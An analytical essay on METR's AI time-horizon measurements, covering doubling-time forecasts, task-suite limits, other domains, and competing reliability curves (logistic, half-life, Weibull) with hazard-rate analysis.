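At 207 days each, three doublings take 621 days, ending on 7 November 2026. At 131 days each they take 393 days, and at 89 days each they take 267. From the same starting point, each doubling time also gives a predicted horizon for any date in between. The table compares the predictions with METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026.

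| Doubling time | Date for eight hours | Predicted for 24 November 2025 | Predicted for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 7 November 2026 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 11 min |
| 131 days | 24 March 2026 | 4 h 14 min | 6 h 14 min |
| 89 days | 18 November 2025 | 8 h 23 min | 14 h 48 min |
| METR's estimates | February 2026 | 5 h 20 min | about 12 h |

The long-run trend was too slow. It reached a full workday nine months later than METR's estimates did, and by November 2025 the best model's horizon was already twice what the trend predicted.

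The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and Lee warns that the recent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. He notes that the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is double the figure for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Even without Opus 4.6, there is evidence against the 207-day trend. It predicted 150 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is below METR's interval, starting at 170 minutes.

The uncertainty in the 2025 slope does not explain the miss either. With a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the interval, models would have reached eight hours on 7 July 2026, five months after Opus 4.6. The 207-day doubling time gives a date at the end of June 2026 if the extrapolation starts from o3, at 110 minutes in April 2025. That is closer than the November date, because o3 was already ahead of the trend, but it is still almost five months late.

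At 131 days per doubling, the predicted date was about seven weeks late, and at 89 days it was 11 weeks early. We can learn little from errors of that size, because frontier horizons rise in jumps when companies release models. METR's estimates went from roughly six hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 for Opus 4.6, with no frontier model near eight. METR also corrected its fitting code in March 2026, after publishing the estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 but before Lee looked up the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the measured increase between the two models may be slightly off.

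A more serious problem is that the two faster rates were not forecasts. METR published them in January 2026 and calculated them from data that included Claude Opus 4.5. A fitted line usually passes fairly close to the last of its points. Of the models compared here, only Opus 4.6 came later.

Someone redoing the calculation in January could have started from Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, only 0.58 doublings short of eight hours. A doubling time of 89 days gives 15 January 2026, 131 days gives 9 February, and even the long-run figure of 197 days gives 19 March. Opus 4.6 appeared on 5 February, close to the middle date, but the three dates fall within about nine weeks of each other, so one release can't show which doubling time was right.

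### Checks on models outside the fit

A fairer test fits the trend to older models only and then compares it with newer ones. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse, extending the 2023 to 2025 trend, excluding one-step tasks, back to 2019. It agreed with the long-run trend, although growth in the recent period was about 20 per cent faster. This was reasonable evidence that a single line could describe the past, but within a year newer models were ahead of that line.

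Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted. The median ratio of observed to predicted horizon was 3.6, so a typical later model was nearly two doublings above the line.

This is the best available evidence that growth sped up after 2024, at least on METR's tasks, because the later models had no influence on the line. It is weaker than eight out of eight suggests, because the models were all tested on the same tasks, and once progress has moved above an old trend, each new frontier model is likely to be above it too. Malo and colleagues also did the calculation in October 2026, when the fast progress was well known, and they mention that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

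In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra recounts that on 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case the recent acceleration was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

The estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, came out the following month. Cotra did not take the figure literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR rated at more than eight hours, each at least once, and it solved four of them reliably. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. By March her guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She now thought that both the long-run trend and her January forecast were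 too low, even though she had deliberately allowed for faster growth in the forecast.

METR's TH1.1 results don't show which of Cotra's forecasts was better. Malo and colleagues report that the highest estimate in that series is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into hours, so this is not a direct measurement. If he is right, progress in 2026 was faster than Cotra's first median forecast and much slower than her second.

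Other forecasters were too optimistic about the pace. *AI 2027* projected superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model in 2025 would get eight times further than GPT-5.

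The scenario's trend line was at least a few months too fast. Malo and colleagues give the April 2026 model an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, while Naam gives it four hours. Naam adds that the scenario had models doing tasks several months long by November 2026. He notes that the scenario's line described a fast takeoff and that its authors have since revised their forecasts.

Time horizons on METR's tasks grew faster than advance predictions of a constant doubling every seven months, but slower than predictions that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons doubled about every 113 days up to Opus 4.5 and about every 97 days up to Opus 4.6. METR's November figure of 110 days falls between these two estimates, although each estimate depends heavily on two models.

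### From a workday to a work month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that the trend might change or might not hold for real work.

From one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, compared with three for a workday. An error in the doubling time therefore matters about two and a half times as much. If each doubling takes a month longer than expected, the workday arrives three months late and the work month more than seven. The choice of doubling time alone moves the work month by nearly two and a half years:

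| Doubling time | Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour) | Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | May 2029 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | October 2027 | June 2027 |
| 110 days | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 89 days | December 2026 | January 2027 |

Starting from Opus 4.6 narrows the range to about 15 months because fewer doublings remain. Even at the old doubling time of 207 days, the date falls slightly before the range METR gave in 2025. But this assumes that the 12-hour estimate is accurate. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, the same doubling time gives December 2028.

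The dates based on an 89-day doubling time look doubtful. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from one hour to more than 130 hours by mid-November 2026, far above Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. A 131-day doubling time would have brought it to about 28 hours. The comparison is rough because Todd's figure is converted from an index, but it favours the slower rate.

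Malo and colleagues extrapolate from models released up to April 2026 and get September 2027 for tasks that take a work month, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. When they start the fit in 2019 instead of 2023, they get November 2028. Their range reflects only which models are in the fit, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

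## Which tasks are measured and which are left out

All of these dates are for the kind of work in METR's task suites, mostly software work that one person can do alone from written instructions. Whether the dates apply to other work depends on how far models lag behind on it and whether they are improving at it equally fast.

### What the suites contain

The 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite belong to 46 families and cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. In one of the easiest, the agent looks up a fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it repairs the input files of a molecular simulation program, and in a much longer one, it finds a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Each task comes with instructions, from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs long, and often with starting files. A program scores the result. Agents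 can do every task by typing commands and editing text, so none needs a mouse and most involve no images.

The seven RE-Bench tasks are research problems such as making a training script run faster or turning GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. They are open-ended in that a better score is always possible, but a program computes the score. In the 66 one-step tasks, a person or model makes a choice, such as which file is most likely to contain a password or which team should investigate an alert. METR's staff wrote these tasks before seeing any model's answers, to avoid choosing questions that happened to be unusually easy or hard for the models.

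Kwa and colleagues designed most of the HCAST tasks to require skills that employers pay for, and did not try to make the tasks as hard as possible. But Kwa acknowledges in his January note for METR that its staff, like most benchmark developers, still mainly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Work that looks hopeless for models is less likely to be included, and progress may be slowest on that work.

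### How real work differs

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. The first is that their tasks are scored automatically. For example, METR can ask an agent to train a small language model and pass the agent if the model's error is low enough. A customer would reject a model that met this target but took a minute to produce each word. A scoring program catches such a failure only if its author thought of it, so automatically scored tasks tend to leave out judgements about what would be useful. In November 2026, METR added some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at these than at coding.

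The tasks also involve no other people or agents. In METR's eight-hour trading task, the programmer has to preserve every function of the old tool. At a real firm, she might have to ask the traders which functions they still use, and then get them to agree.

Resources are seldom scarce in the measured tasks. On most of them, an agent can rerun its code as often as it likes within a generous overall allowance, whereas a research team with enough computing power for only one large training run has to get the settings right beforehand. One RE-Bench task resembles the team's situation, because the person or agent has to predict the best settings for a training run using only experiments with less than a fiftieth of that run's computing power.

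Agents can also recover from most mistakes on HCAST. If a script crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again, and almost the only fatal mistake is to submit an answer too early. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with chess, where one blunder can lose the game. A single mistake can also do serious damage at work, as when an engineer deletes a company's customer records. METR avoided tasks where one mistake means failure, partly because they would have made the human baselines more expensive.

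The files and programs in METR's tasks rarely change unless the agent changes them. But traffic to a system that runs on hundreds of computers rises and falls during the day, so when the system slows down, an engineer tuning it may struggle to tell whether their last change or the traffic caused it.

Witkin concludes from this list that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic. Naam, who compares METR's chart with data from AI companies, argues that any test a machine can mark is subject to a selection bias towards clear-cut problems. METR largely agrees that benchmarks overstate how well models do at real work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and his colleague Vincent Cheng expect all benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. They don't know whether models' performance on real work lags by a constant factor or improves more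 slowly.

### A lower level or a slower trend

Which of the two it is matters a great deal for the extrapolation. Suppose a model's horizon on some real job is always a quarter of its horizon on METR's tasks. On METR's chart, the line for the job then runs parallel to METR's line but lower. The argument still holds, but the job's line reaches eight hours two doublings later, which is almost nine months at 131 days per doubling.

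If horizons on the job double more slowly than on the measured tasks, the delay grows the further one extrapolates. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate from o1's 39-minute horizon to a work month. In their example, halving the starting horizon postpones the date by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time postpones it by 4.8 years.

### The messiness test

METR's researchers rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness to find out which kind of gap they were facing. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 features that the team expected to be more common in real work and to make tasks harder for models. These include a limited resource, an irreversible mistake that people would be fairly likely to make, an opponent who exploits weak play, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

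Models did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25). Two tasks that were especially hard for their length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when each guess was hard to test. Without easy feedback, the agents often couldn't tell whether their solution was right.

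When METR split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. Models started lower on the messier tasks, but their progress did not stall. This is consistent with messiness delaying progress by a roughly fixed amount, and it is the paper's best evidence that the extrapolation holds beyond the tidiest tasks.

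It is not very strong evidence, because even the messier half was fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points across the whole scale, the success rate for writing the paper would be 47 to 96 points lower than for an average METR task. The relationship can't stay linear over that range, because success rates can't fall below zero, but the calculation shows how far ordinary research work lies outside the data. The messier tasks in the suite also tend to be long, so the comparison of tasks under one hour includes few with high messiness scores. A gain of 40 percentage points in each half also need not mean the same doubling time, because the halves started from different success rates.

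The 8-point penalty could also be too high. The researchers picked features they thought would trouble the models of the time, so the penalty may be smaller for later models. Some kinds of mess also trouble people more than models. Renaming documents is one example, and o1's success rate went up when METR did it.

### Real issues from open-source projects

As another check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real issues from projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. These tasks are closer to paid work in origin, but the benchmark's creators kept only well-specified issues whose fixes a program could check. The horizons again grew exponentially, doubling in about 70 days, much faster than on METR's own tasks.

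METR doubts this speed because the benchmark's annotators probably underestimated the easy issues, which shortens the horizons of weak models. METR counted each issue in the "under 15 minutes" range as 3.9 minutes, but the four it timed took its baseliners about 33 minutes on average. A comparison of the two sets of tasks fits this explanation:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
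|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. But METR's baseliners took more than eight times as long on the easy SWE-bench issues as the estimates. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench horizon by the same factor raises it to 7 minutes and reduces the growth to o1 to about sevenfold, close to the result on METR's tasks. This correction relies on four timed issues, so it's only a plausibility check, but it makes the 70-day doubling time poor evidence that models improve faster on real code. The SWE-bench replication does support exponential growth on a second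 set of software tasks, though it includes only six models.

### Other kinds of work

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extends the method to nine existing benchmarks, most of them outside software engineering. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, cover a much wider range of occupations. They took more than 6,000 written or partly written tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, gave examples of them to 41 language models, and had workers with relevant experience grade the answers. METR's figures below are for the best models of early to mid-2025. In the last row, the horizon pools all 41 models, but the doubling time is for frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

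| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Science questions, maths contests, competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance software) | – | about 20 months |
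| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |
| Written workplace tasks, graded by workers | about 100 hours, or 2.6 hours at a higher standard | 2.7 months |

METR's tasks look typical of the intellectual subjects near the top of the table. That is useful support, but the human times behind it are often rough estimates. Kwa timed himself on questions from one maths benchmark, and for competitive programming he relied on his memory of how long such problems took him when preparing for job interviews. The benchmarks also cover fields where AI is relatively strong. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States according to METR, are almost entirely missing.

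Horizons can differ widely even within office work, as computer use shows. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on the gap between long horizons and slow automation, cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a desktop computer. People take a median of 112 seconds on these jobs and succeed about 73 per cent of the time, while the best systems then scored a little over 40 per cent. OSWorld's creators found a misplaced mouse click in more than three-quarters of the failures they examined. METR found that horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind those for coding but growing about as fast, so the two seem to differ in level rather than in growth rate.

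Driving seems to differ from other tasks in its rate of progress. METR counted an hour on the road without the driver having to take over as success on an hour-long task, and found that the length of task Tesla's cars could handle doubled 0.6 times a year. This result depends on which company's cars are measured. METR thinks Waymo, Google's sister company, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

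The horizon isn't meaningful for some kinds of task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put the model's 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer, and a person can skip through the video. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if doubling the length of tasks raised the odds of failure by less than 28 per cent for most models.

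The workplace tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study would not meet this standard. Doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only about 8 per cent. In the curve fitted to all models together, the success rate falls to 50 per cent at about 100 hours if the answer only has to be good enough to use without edits, and at 2.6 hours if it has to match an average worker's quality. Moving one step up the grading scale cuts the horizon almost fortyfold, although the share of acceptable answers falls only from 60 to 50 per cent.

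The doubling time of 2.7 months is misleading for the same reason. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, frontier models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to 70 per cent. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, that gain is equivalent to handling tasks more than 40 times longer at the same success rate, or over five doublings in 15 months. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to report success rates. They estimate that failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

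Their study covers more occupations than METR's suites, and it is good evidence that models also improve on work that people have to judge because no program can score it. It's less clear why task length matters so little in their results. Mertens and colleagues find that neither the absence of very short tasks nor errors in the reported times easily explains this, and they suspect that the tasks themselves are different. But each prompt contained all the information needed, and models had to answer in at most 700 words without opening files or talking to anyone. This leaves out some of what makes work take a long time. For example, a job that takes days because someone has to gather the facts may have lost much of its difficulty when it was written up as a prompt.

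*Think Fast* (2026) tested models on a broader set of subjects than METR's and did not let them write out their reasoning before they answered. It found that horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with the 182 days it gives for METR's tasks. Because both the tasks and the way of answering differed from METR's, it's unclear how much of the slower growth comes from the choice of tasks. The paper's estimates for individual subjects are noisy, but they suggest that growth rates also vary by subject.

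### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Critics have also objected to the choice of tasks within software. During 2025, the horizons of the leading models rose through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60 per cent of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and in none of its attempts at the six or so tasks of two to four hours. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

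The topics were also public. The paper that introduced HCAST describes its tasks one by one, and many in this range are hacking exercises or machine-learning jobs. A company that wanted a higher place on the chart could write or buy training problems of the same kinds. It might also do this unintentionally, because AI companies already train their models heavily for coding, security and machine learning. The objection is that METR measured the skills companies were working hardest to improve, so progress elsewhere may have been slower, even if no one cheated.

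In reply, defenders of the chart pointed out that the growth rate is based on six years of models and that other benchmarks show similar trends. METR also keeps the content of most tasks private, so outsiders know the topics but not the problems. When METR replaced and added tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. These are good answers to the worry about the small number of tasks, at least for the long-run trend, but they are weaker for short-term growth rates and estimates for single models, which the new suite changed much more. Kwa says that the size of the suite was fine at first but that the shortage of tasks above two hours was becoming a problem.

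A more technical part of the objection was that METR's curve adds little to a plain percentage score, because each model's overall success rate gives nearly the same trend. This is true, and METR relied on it in its study of other fields. On METR's own tasks, horizons calculated from overall scores were usually within 25 per cent of the originals. But the curve doesn't create the exponential growth. Each extra success lengthens a model's horizon, and the growth rate depends on how soon the next model achieves that success. A METR researcher who tried a different curve got the same exponential trend.

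A larger suite of similar tasks would not remove the worry about training. Kwa explains in his note that any task a program can mark can also be used to train a model, and companies train on vast numbers of such tasks. He calls it hard for METR to write tests that don't overstate real-world performance, because its tasks would have to be more realistic than the companies' own. If this training helps less with work that no program can mark, the gap between models' performance on METR's tasks and on that work will widen over time, and the extrapolated dates will be too early by a growing amount.

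### No single set of tasks

Nguyen and Fithian define a model's time horizon over tasks drawn at random from some distribution D, so the same model has a different horizon for each D.

No one has settled what D should be. One could weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, by the wages they earn, or by their importance for AI research, which is METR's main concern. There is also more than one reasonable way to set human times, even for machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of another benchmark, uses language models' estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help, whereas METR timed contractors and let some of them use AI. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa adds that even METR's distribution is loosely defined, so reasonable people could extend it to longer tasks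 in different ways and get quite different trends.

The date when AI reaches an eight-hour horizon can shift by years depending on which tasks are measured. On METR's tasks, it was February 2026. If horizons for computer use were 50 times shorter and doubled every four months, in line with METR's findings from 2025, they would reach eight hours almost two years later, around the start of 2028. A horizon that was one hour in February 2025 and doubled every 373 days would reach eight hours in March 2028. With the same starting point and the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's driving software, it would reach eight hours in February 2030.

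## What success half the time says about reliability

All of those dates are for 50% horizons, the task lengths at which a model fails as often as it succeeds. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% an arbitrary and low bar, and argues that a graph based on that threshold doesn't address reliable performance at all. He was writing in May 2026, after METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April, alarmed people on social media.

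METR uses 50 per cent because it is the easiest success rate to estimate. Near that rate, a model's runs include many successes and failures, whereas an estimate at 99 per cent would depend on a handful of failures. METR's fitted curve covers every success rate, so readers can use it to calculate how much shorter the time horizon becomes when the work has to be more reliable.

### Horizons at 80, 90 and 99 per cent

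Solving METR's logistic formula for the task length gives:

t_p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and t_p is the horizon at success rate p. At 50 per cent the fraction (1 − p)/p equals 1, so t_p equals h. The fraction is 1/4 at 80 per cent, 1/9 at 90 per cent and 1/99 at 99 per cent. When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

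METR's estimates for three leading models show how wide the gap has been:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

For Claude Mythos Preview, the table uses the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours from Malo and colleagues rather than Naam's 4 hours. The 3.1-hour figure is probably more accurate, because Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to METR's individual estimates, whereas Naam mentions a round number while describing a logarithmic chart. The ratio of 5.6 is rough in any case, because METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

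For recent models, the 50% horizon is roughly five times as long as the 80% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of 96 minutes. Solving 4^(1/β) = 5 gives a β of about 0.86, which makes the 90% horizon about 13 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 37 minutes. So a model that completes half of all workday-long tasks would be 90% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half an hour. Its 99% horizon would be about 207 times shorter than its 50% horizon, or a little over two minutes.

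The 80% horizon is more closely tied to the 50% horizon than it looks. METR fits only two numbers for each model, so results on long tasks also affect the estimates for short ones. Kwa warns in his January note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it completes a fifth of the time.

The invented model from the earlier example shows how this happens. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and the formula gives it an 80% horizon of 46 minutes. Suppose its successor does as well on the two short tasks but passes the four-hour task four times out of eight instead of twice, and the eight-hour task five times instead of once. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon to about ten hours but lowers the 80% horizon to 43 minutes, even though the new model does no worse on any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for people who want to measure higher success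 rates, but METR has too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which adds more uncertainty. Moss modelled these differences and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are off by about an order of magnitude.

### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

The two-minute horizon at 99 per cent is inferred from the shape of the curve, and nobody has measured it. Kwa estimates that measuring 99 per cent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A standard calculation gives the same number. A model that fails one task in a hundred has a chance of 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, of passing 300 in a row, so it would take an unbroken run of about that length to provide good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent.

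METR's TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't help much, because a model tends to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. The tasks also have to be diverse, since a suite of similar tasks might leave out the kind the model would fail in actual use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require a set of tasks with almost no faulty ones. If two in a hundred were broken or had the wrong answer on file, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them.

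The logistic curve gives a 99% horizon because it assumes that the failure rate shrinks towards zero as tasks get shorter. Hamilton (2026), who reanalysed METR's data with methods from survival analysis, objects that even the best systems keep some background level of random error. If a model made a careless mistake in 2% of tasks of every length, it would have no 99% horizon, yet its 50% horizon would hardly change. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks barely get harder for models as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so a curve that assumes a steady rise in difficulty is a poor guide in that range.

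Kwa thinks some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, because mistakes in them are serious and hard to detect. METR's results can't show the longest task of this kind that a model can handle.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting minutes of human working time. Its success rate then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

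S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is both the 50% horizon and a half-life. Each additional h of task length halves the success rate, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord's curve follows if the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, is constant. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis.

He reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of these means failing the whole. This also explains why a model that can do one day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on. If it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

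For the model with an eight-hour 50% horizon, the half-life curve gives an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of 7 minutes, compared with 1.6 hours and 2 minutes from the logistic curve. On tasks longer than eight hours, the half-life curve predicts lower success rates than the logistic curve. It predicts 25 per cent rather than about 36 per cent on 16-hour tasks, and 3 per cent rather than 20 per cent on tasks that take a 40-hour work week.

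Ord compared the two curves by eye on six models. His fitted some models better and others worse, and he argued that similar results favoured his curve because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. His curve implies that the 80% horizon is 32 per cent of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 25 per cent, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview it was about 18 per cent, which suggests that the real curve is flatter than his.

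The half-life curve also did not fit METR's human baseliners. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard rate they would have completed about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different abilities.

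### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton tried a curve that allows the hazard rate to change during a task. It uses the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis, which can be written like this:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's half-life curve. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the start of a task, and that the pattern is stronger in people. More powerful models had lower hazard rates overall, but κ showed no relation to model size.

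In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate because κ was clearly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average. That combination should mean a κ closer to the human value, yet Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord suspected that the data for individual models were too noisy.

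The next table compares the three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours. A κ of 0.70 gives the Weibull curve the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve.

| | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 2 h 35 min | 96 min | 96 min |
| 90% horizon | 73 min | 37 min | 33 min |
| 99% horizon | 7 min | 2.3 min | 1.2 min |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 25% | 36% | 32% |
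| Success on 40-hour tasks | 3% | 20% | 12% |

METR's data don't show whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic curve for another seven, while the logistic fitted slightly better in a joint analysis. The two curves give similar horizons at success rates between 20 and 80 per cent, where most of the information is.

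In the table, the two curves have the same 80% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. Ord reports a factor of 20 between the 99% horizons in the fits to METR's data. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

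### What repeated runs can show

In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord had already mentioned a problem with inferring hazard rates from these curves. METR compares success on different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Even if the hazard rate is constant within every task, the average over easy and hard tasks can appear to fall.

Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks, the hard ones, and 16 hours on the other half, the easy ones. It then succeeds on about half of three-hour tasks overall. On 16-hour tasks, it completes almost none of the hard ones and half of the easy ones, for an average of 25 per cent. A constant hazard rate with a half-life of three hours would give less than 3 per cent. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent's hazard rate falls as it works, but on each task the rate is constant.

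Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no amount of data on average success at different task lengths could reveal whether an agent's hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. If β is below 1, all three can produce the same logistic curve. β is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Hamilton's values of κ therefore don't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

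Repeated runs of the same task can provide the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long, because the total amount of work is the same. This applies to easy and hard tasks alike, so it also applies to their average. In the example, two runs both succeed on 36 per cent of four-hour tasks, and single runs succeed on 36 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

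One can therefore test whether the hazard rate is constant by measuring how often two runs of the same task both succeed, then finding how much longer a task must be for single runs to succeed only that often. If it must be twice as long, the hazard rate is constant. A larger factor suggests a falling hazard rate, and a smaller one suggests a rising one.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases, which contain about 41,600 runs on 170 tasks and 24,000 runs on 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval was entirely above a factor of two in any of the main analyses, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard rate. For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median factor was about 1.3 in the older release and 1.4 in the newer one.

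Runs that start together may also fail for a shared reason, such as a server problem, which would make the factor too small. Zhao checked for this by comparing only runs from different batches. The intervals were still entirely below two for all five leading models in the older data and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data.

This seems to suggest that the hazard rate rises during a task, perhaps because small mistakes accumulate. But in the newer data, none of the ten leading models has an interval below two when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The interpretation also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task, which METR's data can't test because they never include the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, the result might just mean that difficulty for AI rises faster than human working time.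 The work is a preprint by a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and reports checking the proofs and results.

Zhao's negative finding is more secure because it follows from a short mathematical argument. Whether the hazard rate falls or rises within tasks doesn't change the average success rates METR observed, so forecasts for a randomly chosen eight-hour task stay the same. The direction matters more for making agents reliable. If mistakes accumulate, hourly checks should help more than if most failures happen at the beginning.

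### How long the 80% horizon takes to catch up

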